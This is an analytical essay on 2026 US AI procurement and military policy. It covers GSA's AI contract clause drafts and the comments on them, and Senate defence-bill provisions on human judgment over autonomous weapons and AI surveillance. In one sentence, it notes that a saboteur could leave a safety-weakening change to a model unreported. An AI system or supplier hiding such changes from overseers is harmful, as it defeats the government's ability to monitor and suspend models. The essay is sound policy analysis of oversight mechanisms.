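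Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through the Schedule. Such a company might have no model of its own and instead send each document to a large developer's model, under a standard online agreement that it accepted with a click and cannot negotiate.

Under the March draft, the company would be responsible for the developer's compliance. Suppose the developer's online agreement forbids mass surveillance, and the department wants to use the tool to search every veteran's correspondence for political extremists, which its lawyers consider legal. The company has promised the department any lawful use, and the clause overrides the developer's terms. But the developer never signed the clause and can cut the company off for breaking the online agreement, so the company has to break one contract or the other.

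The company would also have to promise that the model was American, although the model's developer need not tell the company who labelled the training data. If the company's engineers spent three months teaching the tool to read military medical abbreviations, the government would own the resulting improvement, and the company could not sell it to a private hospital.

The White House budget office has called compliance with its AI rules "material to contract eligibility and payment". Baker Botts argues that this wording lays the groundwork for lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and lets employees sue on the government's behalf. If a developer was breaking the clause, each monthly invoice could count as a separate false claim. The developer could respond that the Supreme Court has held that calling a requirement material does not make it so, and that a company's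 liability depends on what it actually believed, but it would still have to pay lawyers to make that argument.

Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) expected that many contractors would need to renegotiate with the developer. A company that spends $300,000 a year on a model has little bargaining power over a developer with billions in revenue, though a defence contractor spending $30 million might get a special agreement.

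### What the June draft changed

GSA had at first allowed 14 days for comments, though Baker Botts thought the law might require 60. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and put off adding the clause to the Schedule. On 17 June, GSA published a heavily revised draft and invited comments until 3 August. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two versions.

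| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | Only where a language model processes government data; exempts common products such as word processors |
| The government's licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of models that US companies develop and run; incidental foreign components allowed if they pose no security or control risk |
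| The supplier's own material | Supplier keeps its AI system and base models | Also protects the supplier's existing documents and databases |
| Companies further down the chain | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers |
| Ending a contract over ideological bias | Contractor pays reasonable decommissioning costs | The same, but only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, and with a cap |

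The new licence was the GSA's largest retreat. The agency also dropped the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). In the example, the Department of Veterans Affairs could use the tool to summarise medical records because it had ordered the tool for that purpose. To search veterans' correspondence, the department would need a new or amended order, which the company could turn down.

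GSA still gave the clause precedence over suppliers' policies and commercial agreements, so it overrode a usage policy wherever the two conflicted. Without the broad licence, such conflicts would be less common. An agency could also write a very wide scope of work at the start, and a supplier that wanted the business might sign it. But this is roughly the position Amodei had defended, that the government chooses its suppliers and a supplier decides what to sell.

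Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, praised the removal of the lawful-use term. She told Federal News Network that the draft still showed a tension between the administration's priorities and what its career staff seemed to be working on (*GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs*, 2026).

### What the commenters wanted

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). With the broad licence gone, companies wrote mostly about who should be responsible for a model.

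Among the large technology companies, Nvidia and Microsoft worried about open models, which anyone can download and run. The publisher of such a model may never learn that an agency is using it, so it cannot sign the terms a contractor must pass on. Nvidia said this requirement would exclude open models from government work and asked that obligations "follow the data, not the model's authorship". It also cited a July letter in which more than 230 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, called for protecting open-weight models.

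Companies that resell or build on other people's models wanted less responsibility for them. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that GSA had no authority to make a governmentwide rule, and that holding a platform accountable for everything a third party's model does was "irrational". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, asked in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) for a safe harbour, so that a contractor would not be liable if a developer refused to change its terms or disclose information. This would have protected small contractors, such as a 200-person company. The coalition also wanted the clause to override commercial terms only where they affected the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. That would have left developers' usage policies mostly intact, although the coalition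 was concerned with cost and practicality rather than safety.

The PSC (2026), or Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but wanted more time to comply.

Civil liberties groups objected instead to the requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles", in a joint letter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*. The foundation's legal director feared that officials could label content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with its supplier. After what had happened to Anthropic, it was reasonable to worry that officials might use a vague term against a company.

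### The clause GSA adopted

GSA announced the final text on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, Covington reports. It is a class deviation, an approved departure from the agency's usual regulations. It is binding policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule, which will require another round of public comment. Contracting officers can add the clause to existing contracts at their discretion. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule in an update on 6 November.

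*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the changes since June, which do not include a return of the broad licence. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, so a contractor whose staff use a chatbot to draft reports is normally exempt. Most references to "unbiased AI principles" have been removed. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions objectively. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model "at any time". Under the June draft, a suspension would have ended once the supplier had fixed the problem.

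Part of the clause addresses a fear Emil Michael had expressed about Anthropic, that a supplier might change a model without its customer noticing. Suppliers must tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails or makes a model perform worse. Together with the right to test and suspend models, this requirement gives agencies some protection without declaring a supplier a security risk. It wouldn't stop a saboteur, who could leave the change unreported, but it suggests that the Pentagon had milder options to consider before it designated Anthropic.

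The 200-person company is better off than under the March draft, but it still has obligations. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that a "subcontractor" now includes any supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract. The large developer receives the department's documents, so the company must pass the terms on to it, use "best efforts" to vet it, and report material violations within 72 hours. If the company instead downloaded an open model and ran it on its own servers, the developer would not receive the documents and would not have to agree to the terms.

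### Who gains from the clause

The March licence would have helped developers that were willing to sell without restrictions. A developer with a policy against mass surveillance would have had to drop the policy, win an exception from each agency, or leave the market. Anthropic was already off GSA's shared platform, so the licence would mainly have made it harder for the company to return. There is no public evidence that a rival asked for the licence, and its wording was evidently modelled on the Pentagon's own demand.

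The cost of compliance tends to favour large contractors, because much of the spending on lawyers, record-keeping and checks on suppliers is fixed. David Sacks had made the same argument about state AI laws. Jose Arrieta, a former director of GSA's technology schedule who now runs his own company, told Federal News Network that the foreign-ownership terms in the June draft would narrow the field to "hyper scalers only", meaning the giant cloud companies. Sacks's argument fits GSA's clause better than SB 53, because the terms that Will and Wiley describe include no general exemption for small companies.

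Baker Botts expected nearly the opposite from the March draft. Federal sales may be too small a share of a leading AI developer's revenue to justify giving up its usual terms. If such developers left the federal market, agencies would have to buy from smaller and less capable ones. Both predictions could come true, with fewer leading developers selling models and a few big contractors reselling the models still available.

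It is hard to call any of this capture by large contractors. Palantir might well have complied with the clause more easily than its smaller competitors, yet it wanted GSA to abandon the clause. The coalition, which includes small and large companies, asked for changes that would have helped both. The companies' public statements don't show the intent that Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires.

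Industry influence is more likely to be found in what GSA removed. Nvidia got much of what it wanted, since contractors must now pass the terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia sells chips for running AI models, so it gains if companies can easily run open ones. The 200-person company gains too, because it would otherwise depend on a developer it cannot bargain with. GSA also did not give the industry everything it wanted. Contractors need not pass on the foreign-control terms for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data, but they must do so for models released with only their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). That distinction has a plausible security purpose, because outsiders can inspect much more of a fully open model.

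The reaction from civil liberties groups also counts against the idea that GSA sacrificed the public's interests to please suppliers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final terms "a significant improvement" and thought the shorter clause would do less harm, though he warned that officials could still use it to put political pressure on a supplier.

On 23 October, four days after the clause took effect, Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported on a Maryland software company's deal under OneGov, GSA's programme of discounted purchases for the whole government. One contract is little evidence of how hard the clause is on small companies. But this was the first of its kind, so small companies had no direct OneGov deals even before the clause existed. If such deals remain rare, the clause will be only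 one possible reason.

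## Human judgment in Pentagon policy and the 2027 defence bill

On 5 June 2026, while GSA was revising its AI clause, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Six days later the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write much of the existing directive into law. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied its AI, whereas Anthropic's two limits applied only to Claude. Negotiators released a final version of the bill on 8 December, but it is uncertain whether that version keeps the committee's rules on human judgment.

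### The June memorandum

Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Pentagon must then review the directive every year to keep up with the technology. According to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Trump called for "maintaining rigorous oversight" but did not specify who would provide it or how.

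The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security discussed what it should contain, and no new version appears to have become public since. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, even if it does not publish the change. Until a replacement takes effect, the 2023 text remains the policy, including its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

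The phrase about human judgment could easily survive a revision of the directive, because it does little to restrain the Pentagon. The directive restrains the military mainly by requiring two rounds of senior approval. The Pentagon could reduce these to one signature without changing the phrase. When a new version appears, the list of people who must approve a weapon will be a better guide to how strict it is than the general language.

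A revision could also make the policy stricter. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. Under that definition, a model in a data centre that assigned targets to fifty drones would be part of the weapon and could need the same approvals. Just Security called for a smaller change, mostly clearer definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

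On 15 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that the update would increase the risk to civilians, and asked how it would protect American troops from autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had not published the text, so he was predicting its effects, but his worry was reasonable because the president had asked for fewer barriers and had not named any that should stay.

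The revision could also affect OpenAI's contract, which limits the use of its models in autonomous weapons partly by reference to Pentagon policy. OpenAI thinks the contract locks in the 2023 directive, but if it is wrong, a looser directive would also loosen those limits. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not depend on Pentagon policy, so a new directive would not have changed it.

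### The bills of June 2026

The previous year's defence law already contained nearly two dozen provisions on military AI, according to LawAI, a research institute on AI and law. Many aimed to speed up adoption. One provided for a steering committee for policy on advanced AI and another for a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses, but neither limits what a weapon may do.

In June 2026 several members of Congress, nearly all Democrats, were proposing bills on human oversight of military AI. The bills' key phrases sound alike but would impose different requirements.

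| Text | Key phrase | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Senior officials approve most autonomous weapons twice |
| Senator Mark Kelly's bill | "ultimate human responsibility" | The Pentagon's chief weapons tester certifies any weapon that can attack unsupervised |
| Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed's bill | "continuous and rigorous human oversight" | People monitor autonomous weapons and can switch them off; certain uses of AI are illegal |
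| Senator Adam Schiff's bill | "human responsibility over use of force" | The Pentagon writes rules for a clear chain of command over each AI-assisted weapon |
| Representative Don Beyer's bill | "human command responsibility" | This responsibility applies to any use of force involving an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, with exceptions |

Schiff's bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons if they use AI to recommend or rank targets. The directive puts few requirements on semi-autonomous weapons. For example, if a drone's software ranks five vehicles on a road and an operator approves each attack, the directive requires no senior review of the weapon. Schiff's bill would give the Pentagon 90 days to write rules establishing who is in the chain of command for it.

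Of the House bills, Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* has the key phrase closest to "human responsibility for the use of force", the principle Sam Altman announced for OpenAI. Both phrases have the same weakness, since a commander can be responsible for an attack without being able to stop it.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin separately proposed the AI Guardrails Act. But the committee drew mainly on the Coons–Reed and Kelly bills.

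### Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility"

Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot from Arizona, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June, the day before Trump signed the memorandum. Unlike the directive, the bill defines its central phrase. Commanders or operators have ultimate human responsibility if they can understand the circumstances in which a weapon is operating, supervise it, stop it, and make sure that its use complies with the law.

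Kelly then qualified the definition heavily. People must be able to supervise or stop the weapon "when appropriate given system design", and the rules about design apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". If engineers built a drone with no radio link so that an enemy could not jam it, nobody could call it back if it headed for a farm tractor. Its manufacturer could argue that supervision is not appropriate for that design. A law meant to control how weapons are designed would then require less human control over a weapon because of its design.

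The certification rule is much firmer. The military could not field a weapon that could attack without supervision until the director of operational test and evaluation certified that it was reliable and allowed ultimate human responsibility. Before that, an independent team would try to jam the weapon, feed it false signals and manipulate it. The testers would have to repeat their work after any significant software update. Unlike the directive, the bill has no waiver for urgent military need.

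Kelly's amendment would prevent the Pentagon from fielding weapons that can attack unsupervised until they have passed certification tests. Small Wars Journal overstates this when it reports that the amendment would stop the Pentagon from eliminating human involvement in the "kill chain", because a rule for certifying such weapons assumes that the military is allowed to have them.

Kelly also wanted a central record of incidents, modelled on the systems airlines and pilots use to report safety problems. It would include every case in which a weapon selected a target its commander did not intend, even if nobody fired. If a supervisor called off the drone as it dived towards the tractor, that would be recorded. Operators could report incidents without fear of reprisal, and Congress would receive a classified briefing on the trends at least twice a year.

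Near-miss reporting may be the most useful idea in any of the bills. A few years of reports would give Anthropic and the Pentagon better evidence about reliability than they had during their contract dispute in February. It would also help with weapons that don't use language models.

The main drawback of Kelly's approach is delay. A small company whose drones recognise enemy vehicles might update its software every two weeks because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. If the Pentagon counted each update as significant, testers would have to examine the drone 26 times a year. The Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds. The drones would have to wait, or the testers would have to hurry. Kelly's rule would also be hard to combine with Hegseth's earlier request that the newest AI models be in service within 30 days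 of release.

### The Coons–Reed bill

Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, and Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with continuous human oversight.

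Coons and Reed's bill restricts unmonitored weapons more tightly than the directive does. It would require personnel to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons, and operators to be able to switch off a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. The supervisor with forty drones might formally satisfy this rule, but a commander who launched a drone and stopped monitoring it would not.

As an exception, the military could use a weapon without continuous monitoring if the defence secretary found, after a review, that it was safer and more reliable for the purpose than the supervised weapons available. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days, and any one committee could block the weapon by objecting. For example, if tests showed that supervised drones hit the wrong vehicle 5% of the time and unsupervised ones 2%, the secretary could ask to use the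 unsupervised ones.

This exception would largely meet Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons, though not Ramos's. The committees' power to block a weapon might not survive a legal challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot on its own overrule an executive decision, and a single committee has a weaker claim to that power than a whole chamber.

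Coons and Reed also tried to clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment", with less success. They divided weapons into Level 1, which pose little or no risk to people if they fail, and Level 2, which pose a moderate or high risk. But the levels describe how dangerous a weapon is, not how much human judgment it requires, and the bill attaches no extra duty to a Level 2 weapon. An officer who learned that a drone was at Level 2 would still not know whether to approve each strike, watch from a distance, or only choose the area. For AI that is not a weapon, a Level 2 system that uses protected personal data would need a privacy assessment.

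The bill would also make the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for approving weapons, in place of three officials. The under secretary would decide alone before formal development, and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before a weapon enters service. The under secretary was Emil Michael, who had told Amodei that Anthropic's guardrails were unworkable. Whoever holds the post is responsible for developing new technology, so it seems unwise to remove the under secretary for policy, who might have a reason to say no. On the other hand, a verification would expire after three years, while the directive requires another review only after substantial changes. Weapons that had passed the old process would also eventually need a new verification.

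In wartime, the same under secretary could waive the updated legal review required before the military fields a weapon, if the military needs the weapon for "real-world conflict" or there is a compelling national interest. With the United States at war with Iran, the conflict condition would have been easy to meet from the first day.

Both bills allow missile defence. Kelly's bill would not prohibit systems that intercept incoming threats under human supervision, and the Coons–Reed bill exempts supervised weapons that stop attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. These provisions would largely address Michael's question to Amodei about hypersonic missiles.

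### Surveillance in the Coons–Reed bill

Coons and Reed included a prohibition resembling Anthropic's other limit. Without a warrant, the Pentagon could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people believed to be in the United States. It also could not analyse information about them in ways the Constitution forbids, "regardless of the origin of the data used". That wording seems to cover data the government has bought, the gap in the law that worried Amodei.

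But the same sentence ends with an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If existing law lets the Pentagon buy and analyse Americans' location records without a warrant, as Amodei says it does, the exception seems to allow the practice, and the prohibition adds little. OpenAI's contract, as amended in March, protects Americans better because it bars deliberate surveillance of them even with purchased data.

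The committee based its text on this bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the text's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. That comparison can't include Kelly's bill, which has no rule on surveillance.

### What the Senate committee adopted

The committee took most of its language from Coons and Reed and added substantial parts of Kelly's bill, including his design rules and the incident record. The Arms Control Association notes that the Republican majority accepted the provisions into the base text of the defence bill. The combined text requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also keeps the aim to "maximize uses" of the technology.

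Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes three prohibitions. The military could not use AI to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor or profile people in the United States, or to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The headline overstates the limit on lethal force. Pentagon policy has required appropriate levels of human judgment since 2012, and a weapon that meets this requirement would be legal under the committee's text even if it selects its own targets. Putting the requirement into a statute would make it harder to drop, but would not make its meaning much clearer.

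The nuclear prohibition is the most definite. Coons and Reed had proposed barring AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and the committee extended the ban to the decision to detonate one. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposal on nuclear targeting, so software could still help choose which city or missile silo to target, as long as a person decided to launch.

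The same bill would also promote autonomous weapons. It would let the Pentagon create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems under a four-star officer, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The senators evidently expected the military to have many more of these weapons and wanted rules in place for them.

Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that legislation was necessary because the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise a directive without asking Congress. But he thought that without ways to hold people accountable, the provision could preserve "the appearance of human control" while actual control eroded.

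The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, illustrates this worry. Small Wars Journal reports that the attack killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker attributed the strike to outdated information in Maven, Palantir's targeting system, because the building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. According to The New Yorker, a person using Maven needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. A human was in the loop, and each click could be recorded as an exercise of human judgment.

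The committee's rules might not have prevented the strike. Maven helps people choose targets but does not fire weapons itself. The Coons–Reed bill exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" but also requires reviews of AI capabilities in general, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it covers Maven. Kelly's rules would be more useful, because they cover AI capabilities as well as weapons and would require the Pentagon to keep the data behind each choice of target. Investigators could then trace the error to an old database entry, though only after the deaths.

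### From the committee to the December text

The committee approved the whole defence bill on 11 June by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its cost of $1.15 trillion and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. As his vote shows, a senator could write the human oversight provision and still oppose the bill, so the totals are a poor measure of support for human oversight.

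The Iran war also affected the floor votes. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in mid-July because of the war, and most House Democrats opposed the House version for the same reason, though it passed by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House version separately required updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes the final text as a product of the bill the House passed and the one the committee had reported in June. The committee's rules on human judgment therefore entered the negotiations without the full Senate approving them.

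On 8 December the leaders of the two armed services committees released the compromise bill. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the bill does not limit the Iran war or rename the Department of Defense. As of 9 December the bill still had to pass both chambers and go to the president.

The House's version of the bill is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), named after the Republican chairman of the House committee. Its nine divisions include ones on water projects and forests, so members will vote on any human oversight provisions together with much else. The first two titles, on procurement and research, include sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on the degree of autonomy required of unmanned ships. None of their section headings mentions human judgment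 or responsibility in the use of force.

That does not settle whether the Senate's rules survived. Coons and Reed drafted their rules as an addition to the law on military acquisition, which defence bills normally handle in a later title. If the negotiators dropped the rules, the main safeguard remains the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. If they kept them, the final text could contain the words "human judgment" and still change little, depending on details such as the exception for unmonitored weapons, which official certifies those weapons, and the clause allowing otherwise lawful surveillance.

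### Who asked for the rules

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to both armed services committees before the House committee began amending its bill. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the group asked Congress to ensure that members of the armed forces hold "final decision-making authority" over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. This could mean that a soldier must approve each attack, or only that an officer decides to launch the weapon, which Directive 3000.09 already expects.

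ARI quoted Vice President J.D. Vance, who had said in a speech at the Air Force Academy that life-and-death decisions should stay in human hands. Vance is unlikely to have said this to help Anthropic, since he belonged to the administration that had blacklisted the company. But his remark doesn't show that he supported the Senate's rules or thought a supplier should be able to impose its own.

The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) also urged Congress to use the defence bill. The centre, a liberal think tank, was concerned about safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Some academics took a similar view. Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University, called limits on AI in lethal force a "legal, moral, ethical imperative", though he said that human oversight is hard to define.

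The most visible pressure in the other direction came from the White House. The memorandum treated some existing safeguards as barriers, and Hegseth's January strategy had treated moving slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a summary of its bill, says the bill will carry out Trump's priorities and speed up autonomous systems. It does not mention human judgment, but an omission from a one-page summary is weak evidence of opposition. Republicans on the Senate committee had accepted the provisions, so the dispute was not simply between the parties.

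### Whether they wanted the same rule as Anthropic

The fourth test is whether parties with no commercial stake want the same rule as the company. Many such parties shared Anthropic's concern about weapons. Kelly was a combat pilot, Human Rights Watch had criticised the Pentagon's vague standard years earlier, and ARI and the Center for American Progress do not sell AI models. It would be far-fetched to treat all of them as acting for one company, although senators and advocacy groups have their own interests, including elections and donors, and a group's independence depends partly on who funds it.

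Anthropic would not allow Claude in lethal autonomous warfare until models became more reliable, whereas the Senate committee would let any supplier's model take part if the weapon met the standard of human judgment. The bills also apply to missiles and drones that do not use language models, while Anthropic's evidence concerned the behaviour of models like its own. Support for a general system of reviews is therefore only partial support for Anthropic's position.

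Bloomberg Law linked the Senate's provisions to the dispute with Anthropic, and the dispute probably drew senators' attention to the subject. This is a common kind of influence, since a company that loses a public argument with the government will often persuade some legislators to look into the matter. A charge of regulatory capture would need evidence that Anthropic had also shaped the rules.

The wording does not look much like Anthropic's work. The main phrase about judgment comes from the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which was issued before Anthropic existed. The surveillance clause in the Coons–Reed bill preserves existing law, which Amodei had said was inadequate. Anthropic may still have lobbied for the bill in private, since a company can support a law that gives it only part of what it wants. Lobbying would not be improper in itself. The important questions would be what the company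 asked for and whether that would have helped anyone besides Anthropic.

### A law for every supplier

A law would affect competition differently from a contract term because it would bind every developer. Suppose the Pentagon offers $100 million for software to control drones that nobody supervises. If only Anthropic refuses, a rival can take the contract, so Anthropic loses the sale and the drones go into service anyway. Another developer may share Anthropic's doubts about reliability but sign because it expects someone else to do so if it declines. If the law forbids the project, none of them can sell the software, so the cautious companies don't lose the sale to a rival.

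This is a good argument for a law, and it is also how a law could benefit Anthropic. The company would give up nothing, because it had already refused the work, while its rivals would lose the chance to earn $100 million. That difference is a reasonable place to look for a commercial motive.

The benefit to Anthropic is smaller than it first appears. The dominant firm in Salop and Scheffman's model profits from a higher price, but here the Pentagon would not buy the software at all, so Anthropic would gain no revenue. A newcomer would face the same prohibition as OpenAI or Google, so the law would not protect Anthropic from competition in the rest of the market. Testing costs might hurt small weapons makers, as they would hurt the drone company with fortnightly updates under Kelly's bill, but these firms do not compete with Anthropic.

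Anthropic might also gain more directly. The Pentagon insists on contracts that allow any lawful use, and Congress decides what is lawful. If a statute prohibited everything covered by the two limits, Anthropic could sign the Pentagon's standard contract without giving up either limit, and compete for military work again. Rivals would lose the advantage of accepting terms that Anthropic refuses. The bills of June 2026 would not go that far. They leave room for some unsupervised weapons and for surveillance that is already legal, so the standard contract would still allow uses that Anthropic refuses.

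A statute would free the Pentagon from a private veto and give officers one set of rules for all their software, but it would be harder to escape than a contract. If a contract term proves dangerous in wartime, the Pentagon can switch suppliers, and it replaced Claude in about seven months. If an enemy began using swarms of unsupervised drones, and American forces could answer only with similar drones, changing the law might take longer than the battle. A commander might want an unsupervised weapon because it is faster, but the exception Coons and Reed proposed would cover only a weapon that is safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. The secretary could then act in 30 days if no committee objected.
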